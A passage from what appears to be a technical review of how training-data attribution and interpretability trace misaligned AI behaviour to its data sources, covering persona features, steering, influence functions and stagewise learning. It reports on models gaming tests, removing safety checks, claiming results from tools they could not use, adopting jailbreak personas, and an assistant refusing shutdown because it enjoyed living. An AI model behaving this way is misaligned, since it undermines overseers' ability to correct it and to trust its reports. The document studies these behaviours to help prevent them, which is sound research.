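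Filtering out biased documents can also remove useful information about a group, and this risk is greater for groups that a corpus rarely mentions. *Characterizing Stereotypical Bias from Privacy-preserving Pre-Training* (2024) cites evidence that language models associate certain religious groups with violence. If much of the text about such a group is news about violence, a filter meant to remove that association may also delete most of what the model could learn about the group, including reports of violence against its members. Lists of banned words can similarly remove text by people who use those words to describe themselves or to report abuse. A developer can check for this by counting how many mentions of each group a filter deletes, and by testing the retrained model's knowledge of each group as well as its bias.

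Filtering can increase the bias it targets. Pan and colleagues also removed 100 biographies whose text resembled biased answers. Half of these were planted, yet Llama's gender gap grew from 16 to 28 points. The researchers suspect that this method removed useful examples along with biased ones, so the model learned the task less well. Gemma's gap, however, shrank from 8 to 4 points.

Changing words, as in the Pythia experiment, keeps documents that deletion would remove, but it makes some of them false and leaves other words that indicate gender. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) randomly swapped gendered words in raw text before training embeddings and found that this alone didn't eliminate the bias. One reason is that a first name like "John" still suggests a man after "he" has become "she".

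## Tracing a model's internal features to documents

Studies of stereotypes compare a model's training text with its output. Interpretability research looks inside the model for the component responsible for a behavior, such as a sparse autoencoder feature, and tests whether it is responsible by altering it while the model runs. Attribution is the search for the training data that created or strengthened that component.

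Interpretability needs data attribution because suppressing a feature repairs one model but not the data that will train the next one. Attribution in turn needs a target, which can be an internal component of the model, as in Concept Influence.

### How OpenAI found the toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, using activations from the model's middle layer. They then searched its features in four steps:

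1. Run the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and record how active each feature is.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the model towards and away from each of these. Keep the features that make the original model misaligned when added and make misaligned models behave better when subtracted, with at most 10% of answers incoherent.
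4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most.

Ten features remained after the third step. The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect, although it ranked tenth by increase in activity. Another of the ten ranked 573rd. The size of the increase is therefore a poor guide to which features drive the behavior.

The toxic persona feature responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors.

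Wang and colleagues also explain why fine-tuning would strengthen a persona learned in pretraining. A character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so strengthening that character lowers the training loss. But the character also has other habits, which then show up in unrelated conversations. Consistent with this account, after reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers, the written reasoning of the study's reasoning models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or DAN, a well-known jailbreak character. This is good evidence about what fine-tuning changes, but it doesn't identify the pretraining text that taught the models these characters.

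### How much bad data a mixture needs

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active when just 5% of the examples were bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers to the test questions.

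The toxic persona feature was also a sign of a problem that the main misalignment test missed. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on code that cheated its way past automated tests. The model scored 0% on the misalignment test, but the feature was more active than in a model trained on honest code. Other tests then showed that the cheating model was more likely to remove safety checks and to claim results from tools it couldn't use.

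A developer could therefore monitor such features during training, but the experiment's conditions were favorable. The researchers already knew which behavior to look for, and they compared models before and after a short, narrow round of fine-tuning. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to read through all 100 to recognize them. Wang and colleagues say they don't know how well the causal test would work without questions that bring out the behavior.

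The alarm also applies only to the dataset as a whole. When 5% of the data is bad, a developer still needs attribution or a content judge to find the 300 bad examples among the 6,000.

### Four open models

Vetter and colleagues extended the search from fine-tuning data to web text. They used four open models and, for each, a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had published. Instead of comparing a misaligned model with its original version, they compared it with a model trained on sound advice in the same field. With $\bar a_i$ for the average activity of feature $i$ on the 44 questions, they ranked features by

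$$\Delta_i=\bar a_i^{\,\text{harmful}}-\bar a_i^{\,\text{sound}}$$

A feature that responds to any medical conversation rises in both models, so it cancels out.

Most of the 200 features that rose furthest had no obvious connection to misalignment, and many tracked the structure of a prompt. The researchers read descriptions of the features and picked 126 by hand, mostly ones about jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm and role-play. Steering with 25 of them caused misalignment while the answers stayed coherent. The table gives approximate rates.

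| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

The 62% came from a Gemma 3 feature that responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil" or "uncensored". When this feature was amplified, the model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes added that the plans were hypothetical.

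Steering alone doesn't seem to have misaligned the models. For three of them, the team also steered with 50 features chosen at random from the same top 200. These produced average misalignment rates of at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the hand-picked features.

Steering could also reverse misalignment. Subtracting a Gemma 2 feature for megalomaniacal declarations lowered the misalignment rate to below 1% in all three fields of advice. But the features that best caused misalignment were not always the ones that best removed it. Amplifying a feature that fine-tuning had weakened could work as well as subtracting one. In Llama trained on bad medical advice, amplifying a feature for statements about being an assistant cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%.

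### The search through a million web documents

The developers of these models have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues instead searched one million web documents from Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, with equal numbers from each of 24 topics. For each of 23 of the features that had caused misalignment, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activity over all tokens in a document. The search took up to eight days for Gemma 3.

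Many of the top documents described villains or domination, including fan pages about fictional antagonists and accounts of coercive relationships or of vigilantes who presented violence as self-defense. Features for sarcasm instead responded to tone, mostly in blogs and opinion pieces, and for some of these features no topic accounted for more than a tenth of the top documents. A filter that removed pages by topic would miss most of the sarcastic documents.

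The search also returned pages that seem to be accidental matches. For example, advertisements for adult content strongly activated some features, apparently because the ads contain urgent calls to action.

### Training on the documents

If villain stories exhibit the trait, training on them might misalign a model. Vetter and colleagues tested this with documents for three features. For each feature, they took the 50,000 documents that activated it most and selected 1,000, using language models' ratings of their quality and harmful content. Another model wrote a user question to match each document, and the lightly cleaned document served as the answer. In a separate version, GPT-4o mini used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The table shows the results for 1,000 examples at the highest learning rate, with the share of incoherent answers in brackets.

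| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents, cleaned | 2.3% (73%) | 4.6% (32%) |
| Random documents | 3.8% (66%) | 1.7% (37%) |
| Synthetic pairs based on retrieved documents | 6.3% (16%) | 10.4% (10%) |
| Synthetic pairs based on random documents | 3.8% (9%) | 4.0% (9%) |

Training on the human-written documents mostly damaged the models' ability to answer at all. Lower learning rates kept the answers more coherent but produced hardly any misalignment. The synthetic pairs misaligned both models, and pairs based on one model's documents could also misalign the other. Gemma 2 reached its highest misalignment rate in these tests, 10.8%, when trained at a lower learning rate on pairs based on Gemma 3's documents. These rates are well below the 17 to 35% that training on harmful advice had caused.

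Vetter and colleagues conclude that most of the misalignment comes from the content of the retrieved documents, and a smaller part comes from the synthetic format. This fits the results for Gemma 3, where random documents led to 4.0% misaligned answers and retrieved documents led to 10.4%. But it doesn't fit those for Gemma 2, where pairs based on random documents produced more than half as much misalignment as pairs based on retrieved ones, and fewer incoherent answers.

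The comparison is also confounded. The retrieved documents were selected for harmful content, but the team used all 1,100 random documents it sampled, so the extra misalignment may come from that selection rather than from the feature. A fairer control would select the most harmful 1,000 of 50,000 random documents in the same way.

The results could also be due to chance. Retrieved documents led to more misalignment in all four comparisons that Vetter and colleagues could make, and the pooled odds of misalignment were 2.3 times as high. But each rate is based on a single training run and only eight questions, and they warn against treating their significance test as calibrated.

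It is unclear why the human-written text failed. The format may be the cause, since web pages don't look like an assistant's answers. But much of the human-written data that Wang and colleagues used consisted of answers to questions, and that data also failed to misalign GPT-4o without making it incoherent. The question-and-answer format is therefore not enough by itself. Perhaps ordinary human mistakes don't suggest a malicious author, or perhaps something about model-written text matters. Testing human-written question-and-answer versions of the villain documents would help separate these explanations.

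Vetter and colleagues suggest that the model already learned the villain character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning only connects this character to the assistant's role. A short synthetic answer in the assistant's voice would make that connection more efficiently than a fan page about a villain.

### Activating a feature and creating it

The search ranks a document $y$ only by $\bar a_i(y;\hat\theta)$, the feature's average activity when the finished model, with parameters $\hat\theta$, processes $y$. The calculation is the same whether or not the model trained on $y$, and nobody outside the companies knows whether these four models did. A claim about the feature's origin is a counterfactual claim about how much weaker the feature would be if the model had trained without the document.

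How strongly a document activates a feature can be a poor measure of how much it contributed to the feature. The adult advertisements activate a feature for harmful agency, but they may have taught the model nothing about it. Documents that activate a feature weakly may also contribute more in total than those that activate it strongly. If each document's contribution were proportional to its activation, the top 1,000 documents, with an average activation of 10, would contribute 10,000 units, while another 99,000 with an average of 1 would contribute 99,000. A document could also help to build a feature without activating it, just as some newspaper articles shifted the gender bias of "astronomy" without containing any of the test's science or arts words.

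To test whether the documents could strengthen the features, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 raw documents that most activated one of its features. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight of these it rose enough to rank among the model's 200 most amplified features. This shows that more training on such text can reinforce a feature the model already has, but not how the model acquired it. Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational.

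### Influence on a single attention head

Influence functions can trace the origin of a model component more directly if they target the component itself. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) applied them to attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They concentrated on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mr. Dursley" and later "Mr.", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word.

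The method uses the influence formula but leaves out the rest of the network. With $\theta_u$ for the weights of head $u$, the score of a training example is

$$\mathcal{I}_u(z)=\nabla_{\theta_u}\phi_u^{\top}\,H_u^{-1}\,p_u(z)$$

Here $p_u(z)$ is the example's push on those weights alone, and $H_u$ is their curvature, estimated with EK-FAC. The target $\phi_u$ measures how much the head raises the score of the correct next token in artificial sequences of repeated random tokens. Because the formula covers only the head's own weights, it misses training examples that help the head by changing an earlier part of the network.

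The team tested the scores by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They scored all the training text from the period when the heads formed, about a million sequences for the smallest model, and selected the highest-scoring sequences, up to 10% of the total. When they prevented the model from learning from these sequences, the induction heads formed later or more weakly. When they inserted extra copies, the heads formed sooner. Making the same changes with random sequences had almost no effect.

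Many of the influential sequences were text that a developer might discard as junk, such as XML files with long encoded strings, LaTeX, or a few letters repeated over and over. Repetition explains only part of their influence, because control text with the same repeated word sequences and a similar mix of sources sped up the heads' development less than the selected text did.

The influential text affected when the heads formed more than whether they did. Models trained with and without the changes eventually reached similar scores. In another test, the head still developed when the team blocked learning from a random 95% of the sequences during the period studied. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads arise from the training text as a whole, and that some sequences merely speed this up.

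The results also show why it is risky to target a single component. Sequences chosen for one induction head also affected the others, so the model seems to learn the general skill from them. But in the 160-million-parameter model, the intervention weakened some heads and strengthened others. A researcher who measured only a weakened head might think the model had lost an ability that had in fact moved to other heads.

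A language model extracted patterns from the influential sequences and wrote programs to generate more text like them. Patterns found with the 14-million-parameter model raised the induction score of the 160-million-parameter model by 9.8%, while patterns found with the larger model raised it by only 2.6%. This result is encouraging for work on larger models, although influence scores for the bad-advice data often transferred poorly between models.

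Chen and colleagues also applied the method to induction heads in OLMo 2 models with up to 7 billion parameters, and to sparse autoencoder features in a small Pythia model. The texts it ranked highest looked plausible. For example, it traced a feature for mathematical notation to LaTeX formulas. But the team did not retrain these models, so they did not test whether those texts influenced the components. An induction head is also easier to trace than a toxic persona because researchers know exactly what it should do and can test it with random tokens.

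### What a pretraining experiment would have to show

To show that villain stories created a toxic persona feature, researchers would have to remove the stories from pretraining and find that the feature then fails to form or is weaker. Vetter and colleagues call this the direct test but say it exceeded their computing budget. The test requires a model with a public corpus and a known training order, such as Olmo 3 or Pythia. As in other retraining tests, researchers would also need comparison runs, one removing random documents (here of the same length and topic as the stories) and another removing text chosen by a toxicity classifier.

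The removal would have to start almost at the beginning of pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* extracts a working direction for evil after just 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, and the effect of steering with it levels off at about 12 billion tokens. The direction may exist even earlier, because the method requires a model that can already write coherent text. Filtering only the last part of the pretraining data could therefore weaken the trait but couldn't prevent it from forming.

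This early start also reduces the compute needed for a first experiment. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, a dozen runs that each stop after 0.22% of pretraining would together use less than 3% of the compute of a full run. They would not be conclusive, because the early direction is only a rough version of the one at the end of pretraining, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. A model this undertrained also couldn't serve as an assistant, so at least a few runs would have to continue to the end.

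Measuring the feature is harder than it sounds. Two models trained separately need not represent a trait by the same direction, so researchers can't simply look for the old feature in the new model. They would have to extract the direction again in each model and test it by steering. Finally, they would fine-tune all the models on the same bad advice and check that each had learned to give it. The possible outcomes would mean different things:

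| Result of removing the documents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The feature is weaker, and bad advice causes less broad misalignment | The documents helped to build a persona that misalignment depends on |
| The feature forms later but is equally strong in the end | The documents only sped up its formation |
| The feature is weaker, but misalignment is unchanged | Bad advice misaligns the model in another way |
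| The feature is as strong as after random removal | The documents activate the feature, but the model can learn it without them |

The third outcome is plausible, because when Grant and colleagues blocked learning along their model's evil vector, the model still became almost as evil as before. The fourth would be hard to interpret if the corpus still contained many other texts about cruelty. News reports, history books and novels require a model to represent malicious people, so researchers would need to remove more and more of this text before concluding that it played no part.

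## How the influence of data changes during training

Some training text helps an induction head form sooner but is not necessary for it, so an example's effect depends partly on when the model sees it. Developmental interpretability studies how a network's internal structure forms during training, usually in stages. The research organization Timaeus has produced much of this work.

Training goes through stages even when the data is simple. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), a transformer learns an artificial language. At first it relies on statistics of two or three neighboring tokens and uses only its initial layers. Later, its middle layers come to represent the text's underlying structure.

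### Why learning happens in stages

The Timaeus researchers explain stages with singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behavior. The theory treats training as Bayesian inference, in which more data shifts probability between possible solutions. For two solutions A and B and $n$ training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favor of A is approximately

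$$n\,(L_B-L_A)+(c_B-c_A)\log n$$

Here $L$ is a solution's average loss and $c$ is its local learning coefficient, which measures its complexity. The coefficient is low when many changes to the parameters leave the loss almost unchanged.

Suppose B has a loss 0.01 lower than A's but a coefficient 10 higher. With 1,000 examples, B gains 10 from its better fit but has an extra complexity penalty of 69, so A is more probable. With 10,000 examples, the gain is 100 and the extra penalty is 92, so B is more probable. The fit term grows faster than the complexity term, and the switch from one solution to the other is a stage boundary. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) estimates the coefficient to identify stages in small transformers.

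The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, but real networks learn by gradient descent. Some experiments support the claim that gradient descent favors the same solutions, but there is no general proof.

### An example that helps early and hinders later

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) show why a single influence score can mislead. They trained a small two-layer network to list the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat and a sparrow. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then one mammal from another.

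While the network was learning what animals have in common, training on the dog helped it learn about the sparrow. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made the network worse on the sparrow. The researchers confirmed such reversals by retraining without one item and comparing the losses throughout training. They also tried leaving out the dog for only 100 passes through the data at a time. Leaving it out around pass 3,000 harmed learning about the cat most, and leaving it out around pass 6,000 helped most.

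A score from the finished model reflects only the last of these stages. Methods such as TracIn add up an example's effects over several saved versions of a model, so opposite effects can cancel out. If an example strengthens a behavior by 3 units early in training and weakens it by 3 units later, the total is zero. That total may be the right one for deciding whether to delete the example altogether, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, but it doesn't show developers that they could use the example in only one part of the run.

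### The Bayesian influence function

To follow influence over time, researchers need a score that makes sense before training has finished. The classical formula assumes a minimum of the loss and an invertible curvature matrix, and a half-trained network has neither. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse curvature with a covariance. Instead of one setting of the parameters, they consider a cloud of settings around the trained ones, $\hat\theta$:

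$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_k b_k\,L(z_k,\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2\Big)$$

Each $b_k$ is the weight of a training example, normally 1. Settings with a low training loss are more probable, and $\gamma$ keeps the cloud close to $\hat\theta$. The Bayesian influence of example $z_i$ is the rate at which the average behavior over the cloud changes as $b_i$ increases. Differentiating the average gives

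$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]}{\partial b_i}=-\text{Cov}\big(L(z_i,\theta),\,\phi(\theta)\big)$$

An example therefore gets a high score if the behavior $\phi$ tends to be stronger where the loss on the example is lower. If the behavior is the log-probability of a harmful answer, the score is the covariance between the loss on the example and the loss on that answer.

The earlier toy model, a single number fitted to ten points with an average of 5, shows that the Bayesian and classical formulas can agree. With $\gamma$ at zero, the cloud is a normal distribution around 5 with a variance of 0.1. The score of the point at 14 is its distance from the average times this variance, or $9\times0.1=0.9$, which matches the classical formula's prediction for deleting the point. For a neural network, the leading term of the Bayesian score is the classical score with $\gamma$ as the damping, but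 the covariance also includes higher-order effects that the classical formula leaves out.

Nobody can compute the cloud exactly, so Kreer and colleagues sample from it by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

1. Start from the trained parameters.
2. Take a small step that lowers the loss on a random batch of training data, pulls the parameters back towards $\hat\theta$ and adds random noise.
3. Run the model on every example to be scored and every target text, and record the losses.
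4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually in several independent chains, and compute the covariances from the recorded losses.

With step size $\eta$, batch $B_t$ of $m$ examples and a constant $\beta$ that sets how strongly the data constrains the cloud, step 2 is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{z\in B_t}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_t)+\gamma(\theta_t-\hat\theta)\Big)+\text{noise of variance }\eta$$

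The method assumes that the sampler explores the cloud properly, which is hard to guarantee for a neural network. The user must also choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which help define the cloud, so changing them changes what is measured. For the toy network, Lee and colleagues reported the settings that best matched retraining, which makes the match less impressive. However, their exact mathematical solution of the network and the classical formula with damping both gave the same pattern. A developer can therefore use existing tools to look for influence that depends on the stage of training.

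### Accuracy and cost compared with EK-FAC

Kreer and colleagues tested the scores by retraining a small image classifier 100 times on random subsets of its data and correlating the predicted losses with the measured ones. The Bayesian scores did about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones. But all the correlations varied substantially with the random seed. They conclude that either this test is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effects of individual examples.

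The Bayesian scores did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, on 100 random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. The correlation was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for a plain gradient dot product and only 0.110 for the Bayesian scores, which was their best result from a wide search over settings. They attribute the gap to the sampling and expect to close it. So far, their claim of state-of-the-art accuracy holds only for images.

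The two methods can also disagree on whether an example helps or hurts. For a photograph of a lemon, the Bayesian method rated pictures of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC rated them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suspect that both are right at different levels of detail, because oranges teach a model about fruit but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. Similarly, examples of blunt but accurate criticism could teach a model not to flatter but also make it ruder, so whether a developer keeps them might depend on the method used.

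On the largest Pythia models tested, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC. But the test covered only 400 training sequences and 18 targets, and EK-FAC spent much of its time on a curvature estimate that a developer could reuse. The Bayesian method needs no such preparation, but it has to run the model on every scored example at every draw. At the 2,000 draws used in this comparison, each example requires 2,000 runs, while computing one gradient takes about as much compute as three runs. For millions of examples and a single target, the Bayesian method would take several hundred times as much compute as gradient similarity. Slides for the work's 2026 conference presentation, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026), list a model size of about 3 billion parameters and a scale of 50 million tokens among the limitations.

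The method is better suited to small, fine-grained analyses. One set of draws gives the influence of every token on every other token, whereas EK-FAC would need a separate pass for each token. In Pythia-2.8B, the scores linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three".

### Critical periods in language models

The covariance formula also predicts when influence should peak. Suppose a model is passing from solution A to solution B, and the cloud has a share $\pi$ of its probability around A. The covariance between the losses on a training example $i$ and a target text $j$ then includes the term

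$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(\bar L_i^{A}-\bar L_i^{B})\,(\bar L_j^{A}-\bar L_j^{B})$$

where $\bar L_i^A$ is the average loss on the example around A. If B lowers the loss by 1 on the example and by 2 on the target, this term is 0.5 when the probability is evenly split, but only 0.02 when 99% of it is around one solution. Examples on which the two solutions differ most should therefore have a spike in influence during the transition. The rest of the covariance is the average influence within each solution, which can have a different sign before and after.

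Lee and colleagues looked for changes in influence across saved versions of Pythia-14M. Tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to influence one another more strongly after only 128 training steps, and this influence peaked at around 30,000 steps. Very early in training, learning from opening brackets helped the model learn about closing brackets, and vice versa. As the model learned to tell them apart, learning from one began to interfere with learning about the other.

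The team then tested whether timing matters by training a transformer with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps. In separate runs, they made repeated patterns count four times as much for 500 steps, starting at different points in training. Without this change, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Adding the extra weight at the start of training delayed the heads or kept them from forming properly. Adding it at step 2,000 made little difference, and adding it at step 4,000 or 5,000 made the heads form sooner, as early as step 5,000. The Bayesian scores of the unaltered model had predicted this order.

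All runs shared the same initial parameters and data order, so only the change in weighting can explain the differences. But the last period of extra weight ended before the heads would normally have formed, so the results fit both a critical period and a simpler rule that extra weight works better the later it is applied. Testing extra weight after step 7,000 would help distinguish these two explanations.

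### Susceptibilities

A Bayesian influence score describes how the data affects a model's output. A susceptibility describes how it affects one component, such as an attention head. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define it as the rate at which a measurement of the component changes when the training data shifts slightly, for example towards legal text or towards one particular token in its context. For component $C$ and a token $z$ in context, it is

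$$\chi_C(z)=-\text{Cov}\big(\phi_C(\theta),\,L(z,\theta)-\bar L(\theta)\big)$$

where $\bar L$ is the average loss on all text. To compute $\phi_C$, the researchers hold the rest of the network fixed, vary only the component's parameters and record how much $\bar L$ rises. After they subtract each component's average, a negative value means that the component helps to predict the token, and a positive value means that it works against it.

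Baker and colleagues measured the susceptibilities of the 16 attention heads in a 3-million-parameter transformer and looked for the main patterns in the resulting table. The strongest pattern accounted for more than 95% of the variation and separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others. It accounted for less than 2%, but it appeared in all four models the team trained from different random seeds. Earlier experiments had already identified these heads, so the result shows that the method can recover a known structure but is weaker evidence that it can find an unknown one.

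*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks susceptibilities through training and reports that they develop very similarly across four seeds. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 780,000 tokens and all the attention heads of Pythia-14M. It found 510 groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities, such as words that open a sentence or exponents in a formula. Half of the groups matched a sparse autoencoder feature from a somewhat larger Pythia model, and the groups stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Scaling further takes a lot of computation because each component requires its own round of sampling.

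### From measuring structure to choosing data

If susceptibilities predict how a shift in the data changes a model's structure, a developer can also run the calculation backwards. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the predicted change in structure as $d\mu=\chi\,dh$, where $dh$ is the change in the data mixture and $\chi$ the table of susceptibilities. The smallest change in the mixture that produces a desired change in structure is then

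$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a table that may not have one. With this method they sped up or delayed the induction circuit in a small language model by changing the weight of selected tokens.

Their other experiment is closer to a safety problem. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to judge whether a string of brackets was balanced, using data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other only counts them to check that there are as many opening as closing brackets. Only the counting rule accepts a string such as ")(". They estimated how each training string affected the local learning coefficient of each solution, then changed the mixture of training strings to make the unwanted solution more complex. This shifted the proportion of retrained models that learned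 each rule.

Narrow fine-tuning presents a similar choice. A model trained on insecure code can fit the data by learning only to write insecure code, or by becoming malicious in general. To apply patterning, a developer would need a model of each kind, because the calculation uses measurements of both solutions. Kaczér and colleagues already came close to the narrow solution by mixing in a little selected safe data, so patterning would have to improve on a much simpler remedy.

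### When to intervene and which checkpoints to score

The Timaeus experiments concern image labels and basic structures in text, such as brackets and repeated tokens. None of those described here changed training data to reduce an unsafe behavior, and their retraining tests on language models used models with at most 14 million parameters. The case for using stage-dependent influence in safety work is so far an extrapolation from these results.

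Reddy and colleagues' results on insecure code suggest that the choice of checkpoint matters, because gradients from their Mistral model identified the insecure code only after the model had become misaligned. A developer who has saved intermediate versions should therefore measure the unwanted behavior in each, then score the data using the versions from just before, during and after the behavior's sharpest rise. One ranking is enough if all three agree, but if they disagree, averaging them could cancel out the effect the developer is looking for.

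The evidence is weaker that developers must intervene during a narrow period. Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs worked almost as well when added only at the end of base-model training. Timing may matter more for preventing a trait from forming, since a usable activation direction for evil appears very early in Olmo 3's pretraining.

Fine-tuning runs like Paulo and colleagues' on bad advice are short enough to make it practical to test how timing affects the influence of data on an unsafe behavior. Researchers could keep the data the same and place the most influential fifth of the examples at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, with 12 runs for each order. The learning rate would need to stay constant, because its usual decline would weaken the effect of whatever came last. As a control, a second set of runs would move a random fifth in the same way. If the position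 of the influential examples changed the final misalignment rate more than the position of the random ones did, a single score per example would not fully describe its influence.

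## Whether attribution can find diffuse causes in frontier models

In most of the cases so far, the cause was a small dataset, and the researchers already knew which one. A skeptic can accept those results and still doubt that attribution could explain why a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, deceives its users. The skeptical argument has six premises:

1. Failures such as deception have diffuse causes, spread over very many training examples that each have a small effect.
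2. The effects of training examples don't add up, so scores for single examples can't explain the whole failure.
3. Later training overwrites the traces of pretraining.
4. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples to score.
5. Traits can pass through data that shows no visible sign of them.
6. Outsiders don't have the data, and retraining a frontier model costs too much even for the companies that do.

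Some of these would prevent anyone from finding the cause, while others would only make a correct answer hard to check.

### Equal shares of a failure

Suppose a million documents contribute equally to a failure that occurs in 10% of a model's answers. Removing 1% of the documents lowers the rate to 9.9%. Detecting this drop takes about 1.4 million responses per model, by the formula given earlier. Variation between training runs is an even bigger obstacle. If the rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between identical runs, the test also needs about 14,000 runs per dataset.

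| Share of the documents removed | Failure rate | Responses per model | Training runs per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 1,400,000 | 14,000 |
| 10% | 9% | 14,000 | 140 |
| 50% | 5% | 570 | 6 |

When a million documents contribute equally to a failure, even a perfect attribution method would give them all the same score, so a developer couldn't pick out a 1% that matters more than the rest. The developer could still learn which million documents are involved, because removing all of them would end the failure.

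Nobody has measured whether deception is this diffuse, and the evidence on related traits is mixed. The 100 harmless-looking examples were enough to weaken Llama's safety, which Reddy and colleagues cite as a sign that a small subset of the data drives such damage. But the experiment didn't show that those examples caused most of the harm in the full dataset. When Reddy and colleagues removed a fifth of Tulu 3, the Qwen model kept more than three quarters of its vulnerability to the GCG attack, though some of that vulnerability may not have come from Tulu 3.

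*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found signs of a diffuse cause. Its predictions of how a dataset would shift a model's values stayed about the same when they used only 1% of the data, which suggests that a small sample is enough to measure a diffuse cause. The study then scored conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, by how strongly they favored safety, and split the collection in half by score. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on the safer half made it safer than fine-tuning on the whole collection. So scores can help with a diffuse cause if developers use them to divide the data into large groups. Fine-tuning on halves that opposed the dataset's overall direction produced smaller and less predictable changes.

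### How influence is spread in a 52-billion-parameter model

Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic examined the spread of influence in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They applied EK-FAC to four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Even the largest was far smaller than the leading models of the time.

One of the traced responses came from an early Anthropic assistant. A user told it that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant refused and said it enjoyed living and learning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which Hal, a ship's computer, pleads with the crew to stay. The next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. For the smallest model, the top texts included a report on Israeli coalition politics, which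 shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the response but was otherwise unrelated.

Grosse and colleagues also traced two responses in which the assistant played a power-seeking AI. For the largest model, the highest-ranked texts were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. They found no near-identical sentences in the training data, so they conclude that the assistant was probably imitating such texts at an abstract level.

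Influence was spread unevenly across many texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of the scanned sequences accounted for 12 to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the response. If a failure rate were proportional to that total, removing the top 1% would lower it from 10% to between 4.8% and 8.8%, whereas with equal shares it would fall only to 9.9%. This estimate is crude because it ignores sequences with negative influence and because the scores concern the probability of one particular text. But it suggests that the example of equal shares is too pessimistic.

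A small fraction of the training data supplies most of the influence on a response, but Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) still describes that influence as diffuse. Even 1% of a scan of 10 million sequences is 100,000 sequences, and each one matters little. An influence score of 1 would mean that one more copy of a sequence multiplies the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. In the largest model, none of the eight responses plotted had a sequence with a score that high, and scores above 0.1 were rare.

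If the assistant had refused shutdown because it was planning to protect its goals, one might expect texts about complex plans near the top of the ranking. The team found none and took this as weak evidence against planning. But they acknowledge that a general planning ability could draw on so many examples that no single sequence would stand out. Ranking single texts is therefore better at detecting imitation than at ruling out deliberate deception, the failure the skeptic worries about most.

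The attribution scores have been only partly tested. Retraining models to check them would have taken too much compute, so Grosse and colleagues compared the scores with the effect of making a model fit a single sequence slightly more closely, using models with up to 810 million parameters. They also scored only pretraining data, although the responses they traced came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant.

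### Effects that don't add up

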